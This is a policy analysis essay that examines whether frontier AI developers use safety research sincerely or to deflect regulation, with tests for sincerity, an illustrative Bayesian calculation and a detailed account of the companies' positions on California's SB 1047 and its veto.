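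For risks that appear only after release, Strauss and colleagues propose access to companies' operating records. Verified academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand records by subpoena. They compare the scheme to suspicious activity reports. The law requires banks to file these reports on possible crimes and protects them from civil liability for reporting in good faith. Companies already use much of the necessary monitoring software to improve their own products.

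## What evidence would tell sincere from deflective use?

Because the same research can strengthen or weaken the case for a law, we can't tell from the research alone whether a company is using it to deflect regulation. We have to look at what the company does when a legislature proposes to regulate it. Most conduct fits more than one explanation, so the most useful evidence is conduct that is likely under one explanation and unlikely under the others.

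### Five explanations

A company that uses safety research to deflect regulation would probably oppose almost any bill that would constrain it, however well drafted. It might still praise regulation in general, especially when no bill is near a vote.

A company sincerely worried about its technology should support some bills that constrain it. Caution puts a company at a disadvantage when its competitors don't share it, so a law that binds everyone can help a worried company act as it already wants to. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds a related benefit in a theoretical model of a developer and the companies that adapt its technology to particular uses. Appropriate standards for both made the technology safer and better than it was without regulation, because the rules committed both sides. But a sincere company will also oppose bills it thinks are bad.

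A company that wants to entrench itself will also support some bills, but it will choose rules that cost its rivals more than they cost it.

A company may also be divided, with researchers who want a law that its lobbyists are trying to stop. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought that some people in industry genuinely support regulation, but that others with more selfish aims can co-opt their positions. A divided company's papers might describe a danger as urgent while its letters to legislators suggest that it can wait, but a deflecting company could produce the same contradictory documents. Open dissent would be better evidence of a real division, such as researchers resigning over a bill or publicly supporting one that their employer opposes.

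Finally, a company's leaders may believe what they say partly because it suits them. An executive whose fortune depends on releasing models may honestly think every bill is premature. Because nobody is lying, the company's public and private statements will agree. Evidence of this bias would be honest mistakes that nearly always favour the company, and opinions that change when its commercial interests do.

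### The charge of entrenchment

Anthropic has faced the most prominent charge of entrenchment. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

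Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives an economic argument for the charge. An audit costs about the same whatever the size of the company, so a large company can afford it more easily than a startup. Liability grows with what a product does, so it would cost a large company more. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay that asked Congress to require audits but, according to Townhall, did not mention product liability. A company that wanted to burden its rivals would also ask for audits and leave out liability.

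Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan commentary, claims that Anthropic's founders and investors have close ties to the organisations likely to evaluate models, and that mandatory outside evaluation would therefore give the company influence over its competitors.

The critics can accept that some AI safety campaigners are sincere. According to the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", Baptists supported bans on alcohol for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they profited from illegal sales. The R Street Institute, a think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists.

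The fixed-cost argument is weaker than it looks, because the rules in Anthropic's June 2026 framework would not apply to startups. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that they would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The rules could still burden a large rival, a company about to cross the threshold, or a developer of open models, which can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Anthony Cimino of Anthropic says, in the statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, that the company's draft federal bill would preserve state common law on liability.

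Independent experts have worried more about weak rules than about rules that exclude competitors. In 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues held in early 2024, most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and two of those doubted this was happening. One said the cost of training runs, which had reached a billion dollars, was a much bigger barrier to new companies than any regulation. The other thought AI companies did not yet have enough commercial success to protect. The second reason is less persuasive now that, according to Hot Air, Anthropic has gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

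People on both sides of the dispute have interests in it. Sacks is a venture capitalist. Fortune (2025) reported that Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", is a partner in a firm that has invested in the company. *Reverse regulatory capture*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that companies can also complain of capture to stop a rule they dislike. It recommends being equally sceptical of companies that argue for regulation and those that argue against it.

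Entrenchment and deflection are opposite charges, but a company could be guilty of both. It might want a federal law with modest duties, which would replace stricter state laws but still burden its rivals.

### Why cheap statements carry little weight

A company that wants to avoid regulation and a company that would welcome it can both announce that they take safety seriously. The announcement requires almost no sacrifice from either, so it is weak evidence of which kind of company made it. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science paper, describes the general problem that people can't credibly reveal what they privately know when others know they have a reason to misrepresent it.

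A costly signal is an action that an insincere party would find too expensive to imitate. Suppose looking responsible is worth 30 to any company. A press release costs 1, so sincere and deflecting companies will both publish one. Delaying a new model costs 50. The deflecting company won't do this, because it would lose 20. The sincere company also values the reduction in risk at 25, so the delay is worth 55 to it and it goes ahead. We can therefore tell the two apart by the delay but not by the press release.

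But if a strict bill is about to pass, looking responsible might be worth 60, and then even the deflecting company would delay its model. A sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity only when the company loses more by making it than it could gain politically.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes four kinds of costly signal in AI. A company can tie its hands by making a public commitment that it can't back out of without damaging its reputation. It can pay a sunk cost at the start, for example by building large facilities for testing models. Installment costs come later, as when a company agrees to let others keep verifying what it does. Reducible costs, such as investment in models that are easier to interpret, come at the start, but the company can make up for them over time.

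Much alignment research belongs in this last group. A model that reliably follows instructions is safer and also easier to sell, so a company may recover its spending on the research through its products. The size of a company's alignment budget is therefore weaker evidence of its attitude to regulation than it appears. Public commitments can also be weak evidence, because they constrain a company only if customers, employees or voters notice when it breaks them and penalize it.

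### Seven tests

The table lists seven tests of a company's conduct. They apply equally to its dealings with state legislatures, Congress and the European Union, and some also apply to the promises it offers in place of law.

| Test | Evidence of sincere concern | Evidence of deflection |
|---|---|---|
| Position on a specific bill that binds the company | Supports the bill while its fate is uncertain | Supports regulation in general but opposes each bill |
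| Amendments it requests | Repair faults and keep enforcement | Remove duties, penalties or a regulator's powers |
| Private lobbying and public statements | Match | Lobbyists resist what executives praise |
| Alternative venue | Backs binding rules there | Only objects to the present venue |
| Timing | Commitments come before the threat of a law and outlast it | Commitments appear under threat and lapse afterwards |
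| Use of safety research | Cites it to show the need for a duty or to improve one | Cites it as a reason not to legislate |
| Costs | Bears costs it can't recover | Bears only costs it can recover or avoid |

A company's support for a bill is stronger evidence of sincerity when the bill would make the company change its practices, so we should compare the bill with what the company already does. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law. They would then avoid new compliance costs while forcing competitors to meet the same standard.

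The wording of amendments matters more than their number. One amendment might correct a definition that accidentally covers university laboratories, while another might remove enforcement by replacing fines with voluntary guidance. A request to move duties from developers to the companies that use their AI systems is harder to classify, since those companies know more about how they use them. But *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* presents a model in which weak rules for the downstream companies alone can make the technology less safe than no rules at all. A developer that wants such a shift should therefore be willing to keep some duties.

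A company can also leave a power in a bill but make it hard to use. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) makes this complaint about Anthropic's draft, under which the government could block a model only when it foresaw an imminent danger of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. Distrust of the executive branch, which Charlie Bullock mentions in the comment Mowshowitz quotes, would be a more innocent reason for such limits.

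Outsiders can rarely compare private lobbying with public statements directly. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private. Two opinion pieces, AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) and Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, accuse OpenAI of this. The comparison should include trade associations, which generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, according to one congressional staffer. A company that praises a bill while its association opposes it should at least be willing to disagree with the association in public.

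Written comments to federal agencies are easier to check. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length. This counts against the idea that companies use public comments to overwhelm regulators with technical material, though they may behave differently in private meetings.

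When a company says that another venue would be better, what it does there is evidence of whether it is sincere. A company that wants Congress to act instead of a state should support a federal bill with real duties, and keep supporting it after the state bill has died. Anthropic's draft passes part of this test because it would require developers to test their models, report serious incidents and admit outside evaluators. But it would also override some state laws, so much depends on whether its duties are stronger than the ones it would replace.

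The timing of safety work can mislead, because a frightening accident may prompt both a bill and an honest effort to improve safety. Dropping a safety commitment after the bill fails, while the danger remains, is stronger evidence of deflection. *Reverse regulatory capture* suggests checking what people said before they had a profit incentive. For example, Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, proposed a new form of AI safety regulation and observed that most existing efforts were self-regulation. Clark was working at OpenAI at the time and had not yet co-founded Anthropic, so he can't have adopted this view to suit Anthropic's business. But OpenAI was also an AI company, and his general support for regulation doesn't tell us what he would think of a particular bill.

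The clearest evidence of deflective use is a company citing its safety research as a reason not to legislate. Yew and Judge describe how this argument can sustain itself when companies present their evaluations as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments but too immature to base laws on. The companies then call for more research, which makes the evaluations look more rigorous and the voluntary commitments more adequate. This criticism would largely not apply to a company that also asked for a law requiring it to disclose its results. In either case, the way a company cites its research is evidence of how it uses that research, but not of why.

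Yew and Judge quote Anthropic's 2023 statement that its safety framework "will not alter current uses of Claude". Adopting the framework therefore required the company to give up little at the time, though it could have to give up much more once a model reached one of the framework's thresholds. By contrast, in a November 2026 post quoted by Hot Air, Amodei wrote that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A company can't get back time lost to its competitors, so the delay is better evidence of sincerity than another promise would be. But the account is Amodei's own, and outsiders don't know whether training would otherwise have started on schedule.

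A company's sacrifice also has to bear on regulation to show that the company is sincere about it. The US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over military uses of AI, and a federal judge granted the company a preliminary injunction, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. Anthropic's willingness to risk government business is some evidence that it will give up business for its principles, but weak evidence about whether it would accept a law that regulates how it develops its models.

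### An illustrative calculation

We can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. The numbers below are illustrative and don't describe any real company.

Suppose a company is equally likely to be deflecting or sincere, and a deflecting company would oppose a certain bill 90% of the time. A sincere one would oppose it 40% of the time, because the bill may have faults. Among 100 companies of each kind, 90 deflecting companies and 40 sincere ones would oppose the bill. Opposition therefore raises the probability that a company is deflecting from 50% to 69% (90 of 130).

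The bill would have 70 supporters, 10 of them deflecting and 60 sincere, so a company's support lowers the probability that it is deflecting to 14%. Support is stronger evidence than opposition here, because a sincere company is six times as likely as a deflecting one to support the bill, while a deflecting company is only 2.25 times as likely as a sincere one to oppose it.

The general rule is that the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by this ratio:

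odds of deflection after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if deflecting ÷ chance of the evidence if sincere)

Someone who initially thought deflection was 20% likely would move to 36% after seeing the company oppose the bill, and someone who started at 80% would move to 90%. Both would have reasoned correctly but would still disagree.

A company may oppose five state bills for a single reason, such as a belief that only Congress should regulate AI, in which case the five decisions are not separate pieces of evidence. Suppose that 40% of sincere companies believe this and oppose every state bill, while the other 60% support every one. Suppose also that 90% of deflecting companies oppose every state bill and the rest support them all. Five oppositions are then no more informative than one, and the probability that the company is deflecting stays at 69%. Applying the rule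 to each opposition would multiply the odds by 2.25 five times and raise the probability from 50% to 98%, which is correct only if the decisions are independent of each other once we know whether the company is sincere or deflecting.

Real cases probably fall between these extremes, since companies reconsider their positions to some extent but keep the same executives, lobbyists and draft letters. We would learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as how companies respond to a strong federal bill, than from their response to a sixth state bill. A company that objects only to state regulation has no reason to oppose a federal bill.

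The calculation also leaves out entrenchment. If we add 100 entrenching companies and 80% of them support the bill, it will have 150 supporters, of which 10 are deflecting, 60 are sincere and 80 are entrenching. A supporter is still unlikely to be deflecting, but is now most likely to be entrenching. We would need a bill that imposed costs on large companies and spared their smaller rivals to tell entrenching companies from sincere ones.

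### Faulty bills and hidden motives

If a bill were so badly drafted that 80% of sincere companies would oppose it, opposition would raise the probability of deflection only from 50% to 53%. We therefore can't judge a company's opposition without judging the bill. The opposition is more likely to be sincere if people with no financial stake make the same objections, or if the company changes its position after the legislature addresses those objections.

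A company's success in getting the rule it wanted doesn't reveal its motives. Tran and colleagues cite Daniel Carpenter, a scholar of regulation, for the point that a rule may match what a group wanted even if the group didn't capture the regulator. Birhane and colleagues counted 249 instances of capture mechanisms in 100 news articles, but say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

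Wei and colleagues interviewed experts because most information about industry influence is not public. The tests can show that a company's conduct fits one explanation better than another, but several explanations differ mainly in what executives privately believe. Sincere belief biased by self-interest is the hardest to rule out, since even the company's internal messages would look sincere. The best evidence for it might be a decision in which the company's commercial interest conflicted with its stated principles, together with a record of what its leaders had said about the question before they knew which choice would be more profitable.

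## What did frontier developers do about California's SB 1047?

Several leaders of frontier developers had asked governments for regulation before they faced a bill that would bind them. On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee a new agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a developer that did not meet its safety standards. Two weeks later, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, had signed a letter that March calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and for a government moratorium if the pause could not be arranged quickly.

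A June 2024 analysis for the California Assembly of SB 1047, Scott Wiener's bill on catastrophic harm from AI, cited both documents to show why regulation was urgent. The bill was milder than the system Altman had described. It would have let developers train and release a model without a licence or prior approval from the state, as long as they took certain precautions.

### What the bill required

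The final text of SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of over $10 million. The Assembly's analysis estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the computing power needed to qualify, so the bill would mainly have applied to the next generation.

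The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also qualified. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

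Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer had to publish the protocol but could redact material such as trade secrets. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

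Under the bill, an independent auditor would check compliance every year from 2026. Developers would also have to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model, to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. They would not be allowed to stop employees from warning the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner about a dangerous model, or to punish them for it, even if nobody had broken a law.

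Only the attorney general could sue a developer for breaking these safety rules. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the penalty would be up to $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for each later one. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders. Employees who faced retaliation from their employer could also seek a court order, and victims of a catastrophe kept any rights they had under other laws.

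In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how good its protocol was, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of developers with similar models. Voluntary safety work would therefore have helped set the legal standard. If one company had developed a better test for dangerous capabilities, its competitors would have had a harder time arguing that their weaker tests were reasonable.

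### The amendments of August 2024

The bill had already changed a good deal by the summer. An early version exempted any model whose developer could certify before training that it would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. The Assembly's privacy committee agreed that the exemption made little sense but removed it instead of relaxing it, so a complaint from industry led to a bill that covered more models. The committee also required independent audits from 2028.

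The August amendments mostly made the bill less strict. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) had written to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support SB 1047 but would if the Legislature made all the changes it listed. It wanted to replace most of what it called "pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence. Under its proposal, companies would have to write and publish a safety protocol, but the state would not judge the contents. A company would share liability if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

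Anthropic defended this liability by contrasting AI systems with laptops. Courts would not blame a laptop's maker if a terrorist used it to plan an attack, because the maker could not have prevented that. But an AI system can in principle be trained to refuse to take part in an attack, so in Anthropic's view the developer has a duty to investigate such uses and take reasonable steps against them.

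The committee passed the bill in mid-August with amendments that would make it more acceptable to the technology industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). The table compares the 3 July version of the bill with the changes Anthropic requested and the final version.

| Provision | Version of 3 July | Anthropic's request | Final bill |
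|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Abolish it | Abolished, with some powers moved to an existing agency |
| Safety standard | Protocol gives "reasonable assurance" against critical harm | State does not prescribe the contents | Developer takes "reasonable care" |
| Compliance statement | Certified under penalty of perjury | Remove mentions of perjury | Signed by a senior officer |
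| Publication of protocol | Copy goes to the new division | Publish a redacted version | Publish a redacted version |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2028 | No specific request | Yearly from 2026, under binding state rules |
| Fine-tuned models | Covered from 3 × 10^25 operations | Cover only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Must also cost over $10 million |
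| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Required | Remove | Required |

Anthropic had also objected to a rule on uniform prices for computing power and AI models, and to model deletion as a possible remedy. Neither appears in the final bill. The Legislature did not grant Anthropic's request to narrow the whistleblower protections, and it kept the open-ended clause on other grave harms.

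*California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) quotes Wiener as saying that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of "Anthropic and many others in the industry". Anthropic's letter is the fullest record of who wanted what, but even where an amendment matches a request in the letter, others may have asked for it too. The $10 million minimum for fine-tuned models, for instance, would also have reassured small developers who adapt open models. Wiener said he had made earlier changes for the open-source community.

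The most important change was to the penalties. By Anthropic's account, the July version would have let the state sue a developer for large penalties if it published a thorough protocol and then skipped half of the tests in it, even if no harm had occurred. Under the final bill, the attorney general could ask a court to order the developer to run the tests, but could not fine it unless someone had been harmed or a threat was imminent. Developers would therefore have had less reason to run the tests on time.

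This result differed somewhat from Anthropic's proposal, which would have kept enforcement before harm occurred for companies that failed to publish or implement a protocol, or lied about it. Anthropic's letter does not specify whether the state would enforce this through fines or court orders. In other respects, the final bill left the state with more power than Anthropic wanted, because the attorney general could still seek a court order over any violation.

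Anthropic drew on its own safety work to argue against enforcement before harm occurs. Its leaders had spent months drafting the Responsible Scaling Policy, the industry's first safety framework, and the company still found many ambiguities when it applied the policy to a product launch. Anthropic inferred that a state agency with no experience of building frontier models could easily require the wrong precautions and fix them in place. The argument is serious because a rule that makes developers run an uninformative test takes time away from better tests.

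Deterrence has a serious weakness too, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $20 billion could spend $1 billion on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $200 billion catastrophe by one percentage point. The precaution is worth $2 billion to the public but only $0.2 billion to the company, which can lose at most $20 billion. Liability alone won't persuade the company to take the precaution. Enforcement before harm occurs, or compulsory insurance, could supply the missing incentive, and Anthropic later mentioned regulation of insurance as one possible mechanism.

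Amodei wrote on 21 August to the governor, Gavin Newsom, who would decide whether the bill became law. In this second letter, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and its own proposal. It judged that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain. It still worried that the rules for auditors were ambiguous and that the attorney general might seek court orders too readily. Amodei's assessment was favourable, but he never wrote that the company supported the bill.

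### The other developers and their employees

OpenAI sent its letter opposing the bill on the same day. Jason Kwon acknowledged several months of discussions with Wiener's staff but requested no amendments. Besides the arguments about competition and a patchwork of state laws, OpenAI warned that states would compete with the federal government for the few people who understand risks from AI and weapons, leaving both with too little expertise. Kwon suggested that states work on narrower problems, such as deepfakes and hiring bias, and help build data centres and power plants.

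Wiener replied that the bill only asked large laboratories "to do what they've already committed to doing", which was to test their models for catastrophic risks (TechYes, *OpenAI exec says California's AI safety bill might slow progress*). He also said that OpenAI had acknowledged the bill could be implemented, according to Silicon Republic.

Altman in his testimony and Kwon in his letter both said the federal government should regulate frontier models, but they differed on how much. Altman had described an agency that could stop a developer from operating, and none of the federal bills Kwon endorsed would have created one. Kwon did not mention such an agency in his letter, although it was an obvious place to do so if OpenAI still wanted one.

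Meta, which releases many of its models for anyone to download and modify, also opposed the bill. It argued that the bill would discourage such releases by making developers responsible for what other people did with their models. Google raised concerns and proposed amendments. Musk wrote on X in late August that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill, because he had long favoured regulating AI as governments regulate other risky products. His company xAI would probably have been covered, but it was trying to catch up with OpenAI, so Musk may have minded less than others if the law slowed the leaders down.

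A smaller developer, Imbue, also supported the bill. The campaign website *Support for SB 1047* quotes its letter, in which it called itself one of the few companies that might build a covered model in future and said the bill struck "an appropriate balance". The duties would apply to Imbue only if it built such a model, so it risked less by supporting the bill than Anthropic would have.

Some current and former employees publicly disagreed with their companies. In August, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, two researchers who had left OpenAI because they no longer trusted it to develop AI safely, wrote that they were disappointed but not surprised by its opposition to the bill. They pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation. In September, over 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Newsom in a letter to sign the bill.

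These letters are good evidence that opinion within the companies was divided. A researcher gains little by contradicting an employer on a bill, and current employees risked something by signing. The letters also count against the idea that safety researchers as a group helped the companies avoid regulation. But the signatories chose to sign and were a small fraction of the companies' staff, so we can't tell from the letters what most researchers thought. Another group, mainly current and former OpenAI employees, had already published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June. It argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and the Assembly's analysis of SB 1047 opened with it.

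### The best objections to the bill

#### Federal competence

OpenAI's argument about expertise had merit, because federal agencies know far more than California does about biological and nuclear weapons, and much of what they know is secret. The bill dealt with this partly by requiring the state's regulations and guidance to be consistent with guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute. It also did not apply where federal law preempted it or where its requirements strictly conflicted with a federal contract.

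Members of Congress objected to the bill for reasons that didn't depend on OpenAI's interests. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the amendments for their "additional flexibility and clarity" but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

Anthropic agreed that the federal government might be the best regulator in theory. But it expected AI systems to become capable of serious misuse in as little as one to three years, and doubted that Congress would act in time. Congress had still not passed a law on frontier models by July 2026. A company that objects only to regulation by states should therefore explain what would protect the public until Congress acts. In his letter, Kwon pointed to an executive order and voluntary commitments. In 2024, at least, OpenAI had not endorsed a federal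 bill with duties like those in SB 1047, even though such a bill would have met its objection.

#### Training compute as a threshold

The computing power used in training is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger. According to the Assembly's analysis, models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be harmless, and models trained with a tenth as many might one day cause critical harm. The European Union had set its own threshold at 10^25.

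Fine-tuning makes the problem worse. Leaked figures, which the analysis cites with caution, suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (pieces of text). According to OpenAI's documentation, a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one part in 65 million of the original training data. Under the July version of the bill, the original developer remained responsible for a modified model until someone had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power needed to train a covered model. The analysis casts doubt on whether any developer could guarantee a model's safety after so much further training.

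Starting in 2027, the bill would have let a state agency revise the computing thresholds as training became more efficient. The agency could not have changed the $100 million minimum training cost, so a dangerous model that cost less than that would have stayed outside the law until the Legislature changed it.

Anthropic accepted the threshold because it spared smaller companies. Newsom was the most prominent person to object to it, in his veto message. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing-power threshold. He may have found it more acceptable because SB 53 attached lighter duties to it.

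#### Open models

Some open-source developers feared that the bill would require a way to shut down every copy of a model, including copies on other people's computers. By the final version, the shutdown duty applied only to models the developer controlled.

The duty of care was a harder problem. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and withdraw access. Once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it can do neither, and users can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. Anthropic's laptop comparison is much less persuasive for such a model, because training the original to refuse a request doesn't ensure that modified copies will refuse it. The Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with the user who intends the harm. But if nobody can control a dangerous model after its release, the developer's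 decision to release it is the last chance to prevent that harm.

The August amendments left it unclear whether developers were responsible for cheaply fine-tuned copies of their models. The bill made the developer of a covered model responsible for its "derivatives", meaning modified copies. Read literally, the final definition included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, so a copy that someone had made dangerous for a few hundred dollars would not have counted. The drafters probably didn't intend this, and a court might have held the developer responsible anyway because the original model had "materially enabled" the harm. A developer of open models could reasonably have wanted the wording settled before the bill became law. SB 53 avoided the problem by leaving out the duty of care.

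### The votes and the veto

The Senate passed an earlier version in May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved it the next day by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, an announcement from Senator Scott Wiener's office at the time, gives slightly different totals, including 49 to 15 in the Assembly. By either count, the campaign against the bill did not come close to defeating it in the Legislature, though opposition in the Senate had grown since May even as the bill became milder.

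Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models (Newsom, 2024). He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that its rules did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions. He wanted a law based on "empirical evidence and science", and mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

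The complaint about basic functions is weak, because the bill addressed the worst things a model could be used for. A model that can help design a weapon is dangerous even if nearly everyone uses it to write emails. The complaint about small models is stronger, but it is a reason to add rules for small models, and Newsom did not propose any that addressed catastrophic risk.

Newsom rejected OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, and disagreed that the state had no role in the national security implications of AI. He also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. CalChamber (2024), which welcomed the veto, also called efforts to promote AI safety "critical" but argued that SB 1047 would have stifled innovation.

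### What the companies' conduct is evidence of

By the tests for telling sincere from deflective use, OpenAI's conduct fits deflection better than Anthropic's does. OpenAI had praised regulation in general but opposed the bill that would have bound it. After months of discussions with Wiener's staff, it requested no change that would have let it support the bill. It preferred federal regulation but named no federal bill with comparable duties. We would expect this conduct from a company that wants to avoid regulation, but also from one whose leaders sincerely think that states should not regulate weapons risks. Some members of Congress also opposed SB 1047. The evidence should make us somewhat more suspicious of OpenAI, but a single state bill can't settle the question.

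By the same tests, Anthropic's amendments show signs of deflection. The company asked the Legislature to abolish a regulator, remove the threat of perjury and drop most enforcement before harm occurs. But it offered liability in return and proposed that companies publish their protocols. Its second letter also counts in its favour, because Anthropic told the governor that the bill was probably worth having even though it had got only some of what it wanted. If it had been using the amendments only to delay or kill the bill, it would have had an easy excuse to oppose it, since it had warned in July that it might not support a partly amended version.

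The bill would have required little new work from Anthropic, which described the burden as feasible and the required protocol as similar to the framework it already had. Its second letter is therefore only modest evidence of sincerity. The bill could also have hurt competitors that had no such framework, which partly fits the charge of entrenchment. But smaller companies would largely have been exempt, and Anthropic's largest rivals had their own frameworks.

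We can infer little from the timing of the safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, before Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, so SB 1047 did not prompt them. Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the week the bill first passed the Senate, but governments had organised the summit and the companies came from several countries. We also can't compare the companies' public statements about the bill with what they said in private meetings. Trade associations such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress openly opposed the bill, so companies could benefit from the opposition without signing a letter of their own.

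Both Anthropic and OpenAI cited voluntary safety work against parts of the bill. OpenAI's Kwon mentioned it only in passing, but in July Anthropic used its experience with the Responsible Scaling Policy to argue in more detail that the state should not enforce standards before harm occurs. Anthropic's argument is therefore the clearest example in the debate of a developer using safety work to deflect regulation, although Anthropic ended up among the developers most favourable to the bill.

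Anthropic also used safety work to argue for a law. In August, Amodei wrote to Newsom that some companies still had no framework, that others had been vague about theirs, and that nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its tests. He saw "very little downside" in legally requiring companies to have a protocol and be honest about it. Yew and Judge quote this letter on the immaturity of the science, but Amodei went on to write in the same passage that this immaturity showed the benefit of pushing companies to invest in the science. He argued that the bill would do so by making their protocols relevant to liability.

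The basic idea of alignment research is that developers can train a model to behave well. Even that idea supported the case for liability in Anthropic's July letter. If training didn't affect what a model would help people do, it would be harder to blame the developer for a model that helped a terrorist.

Supporters of SB 1047 relied on the companies' voluntary work more openly than its opponents did. The Assembly's analysis defended the required risk assessments as not onerous because they were close to "procedures these developers already claim to implement". After the veto, Senator Scott Wiener called the companies' commitments admirable but pointed out that they were not enforceable. His office later promoted SB 53 as a bill that "codifies these voluntary commitments". It was awkward for a company that had promised to test for catastrophic risks to argue that a law requiring the tests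 was impossible to follow, but it could still argue that the law was unnecessary or that the wrong government was passing it.

There is good evidence that Anthropic's arguments weakened the bill, since Wiener said he had amended it to meet the company's concerns. There is much less evidence that safety research caused the veto. Newsom did not mention the companies' frameworks, commitments or research in his veto message. But he cited guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was developing, and Anthropic had told him in August that this guidance would probably draw on the institute's collaboration with AI companies. Company research may therefore have contributed indirectly to his view that better evidence was coming. However, he also cited his own agencies' studies of risks to California's infrastructure, and worry about the state's AI industry could have led him to veto the bill without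 any of this work.

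## What positions have companies taken on state laws since?

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, state legislators mostly stopped trying to make developers liable for catastrophes. The Carnegie Endowment noted in July 2025 that the most significant new bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. California, New York and Illinois have since passed such laws, which mainly require developers to publish their safety practices and follow them. A developer that already had a safety framework could therefore support these laws without having to change much. Companies' positions are more revealing on the bills that offered developers legal protection or required outsiders to check their work.

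### California's SB 53

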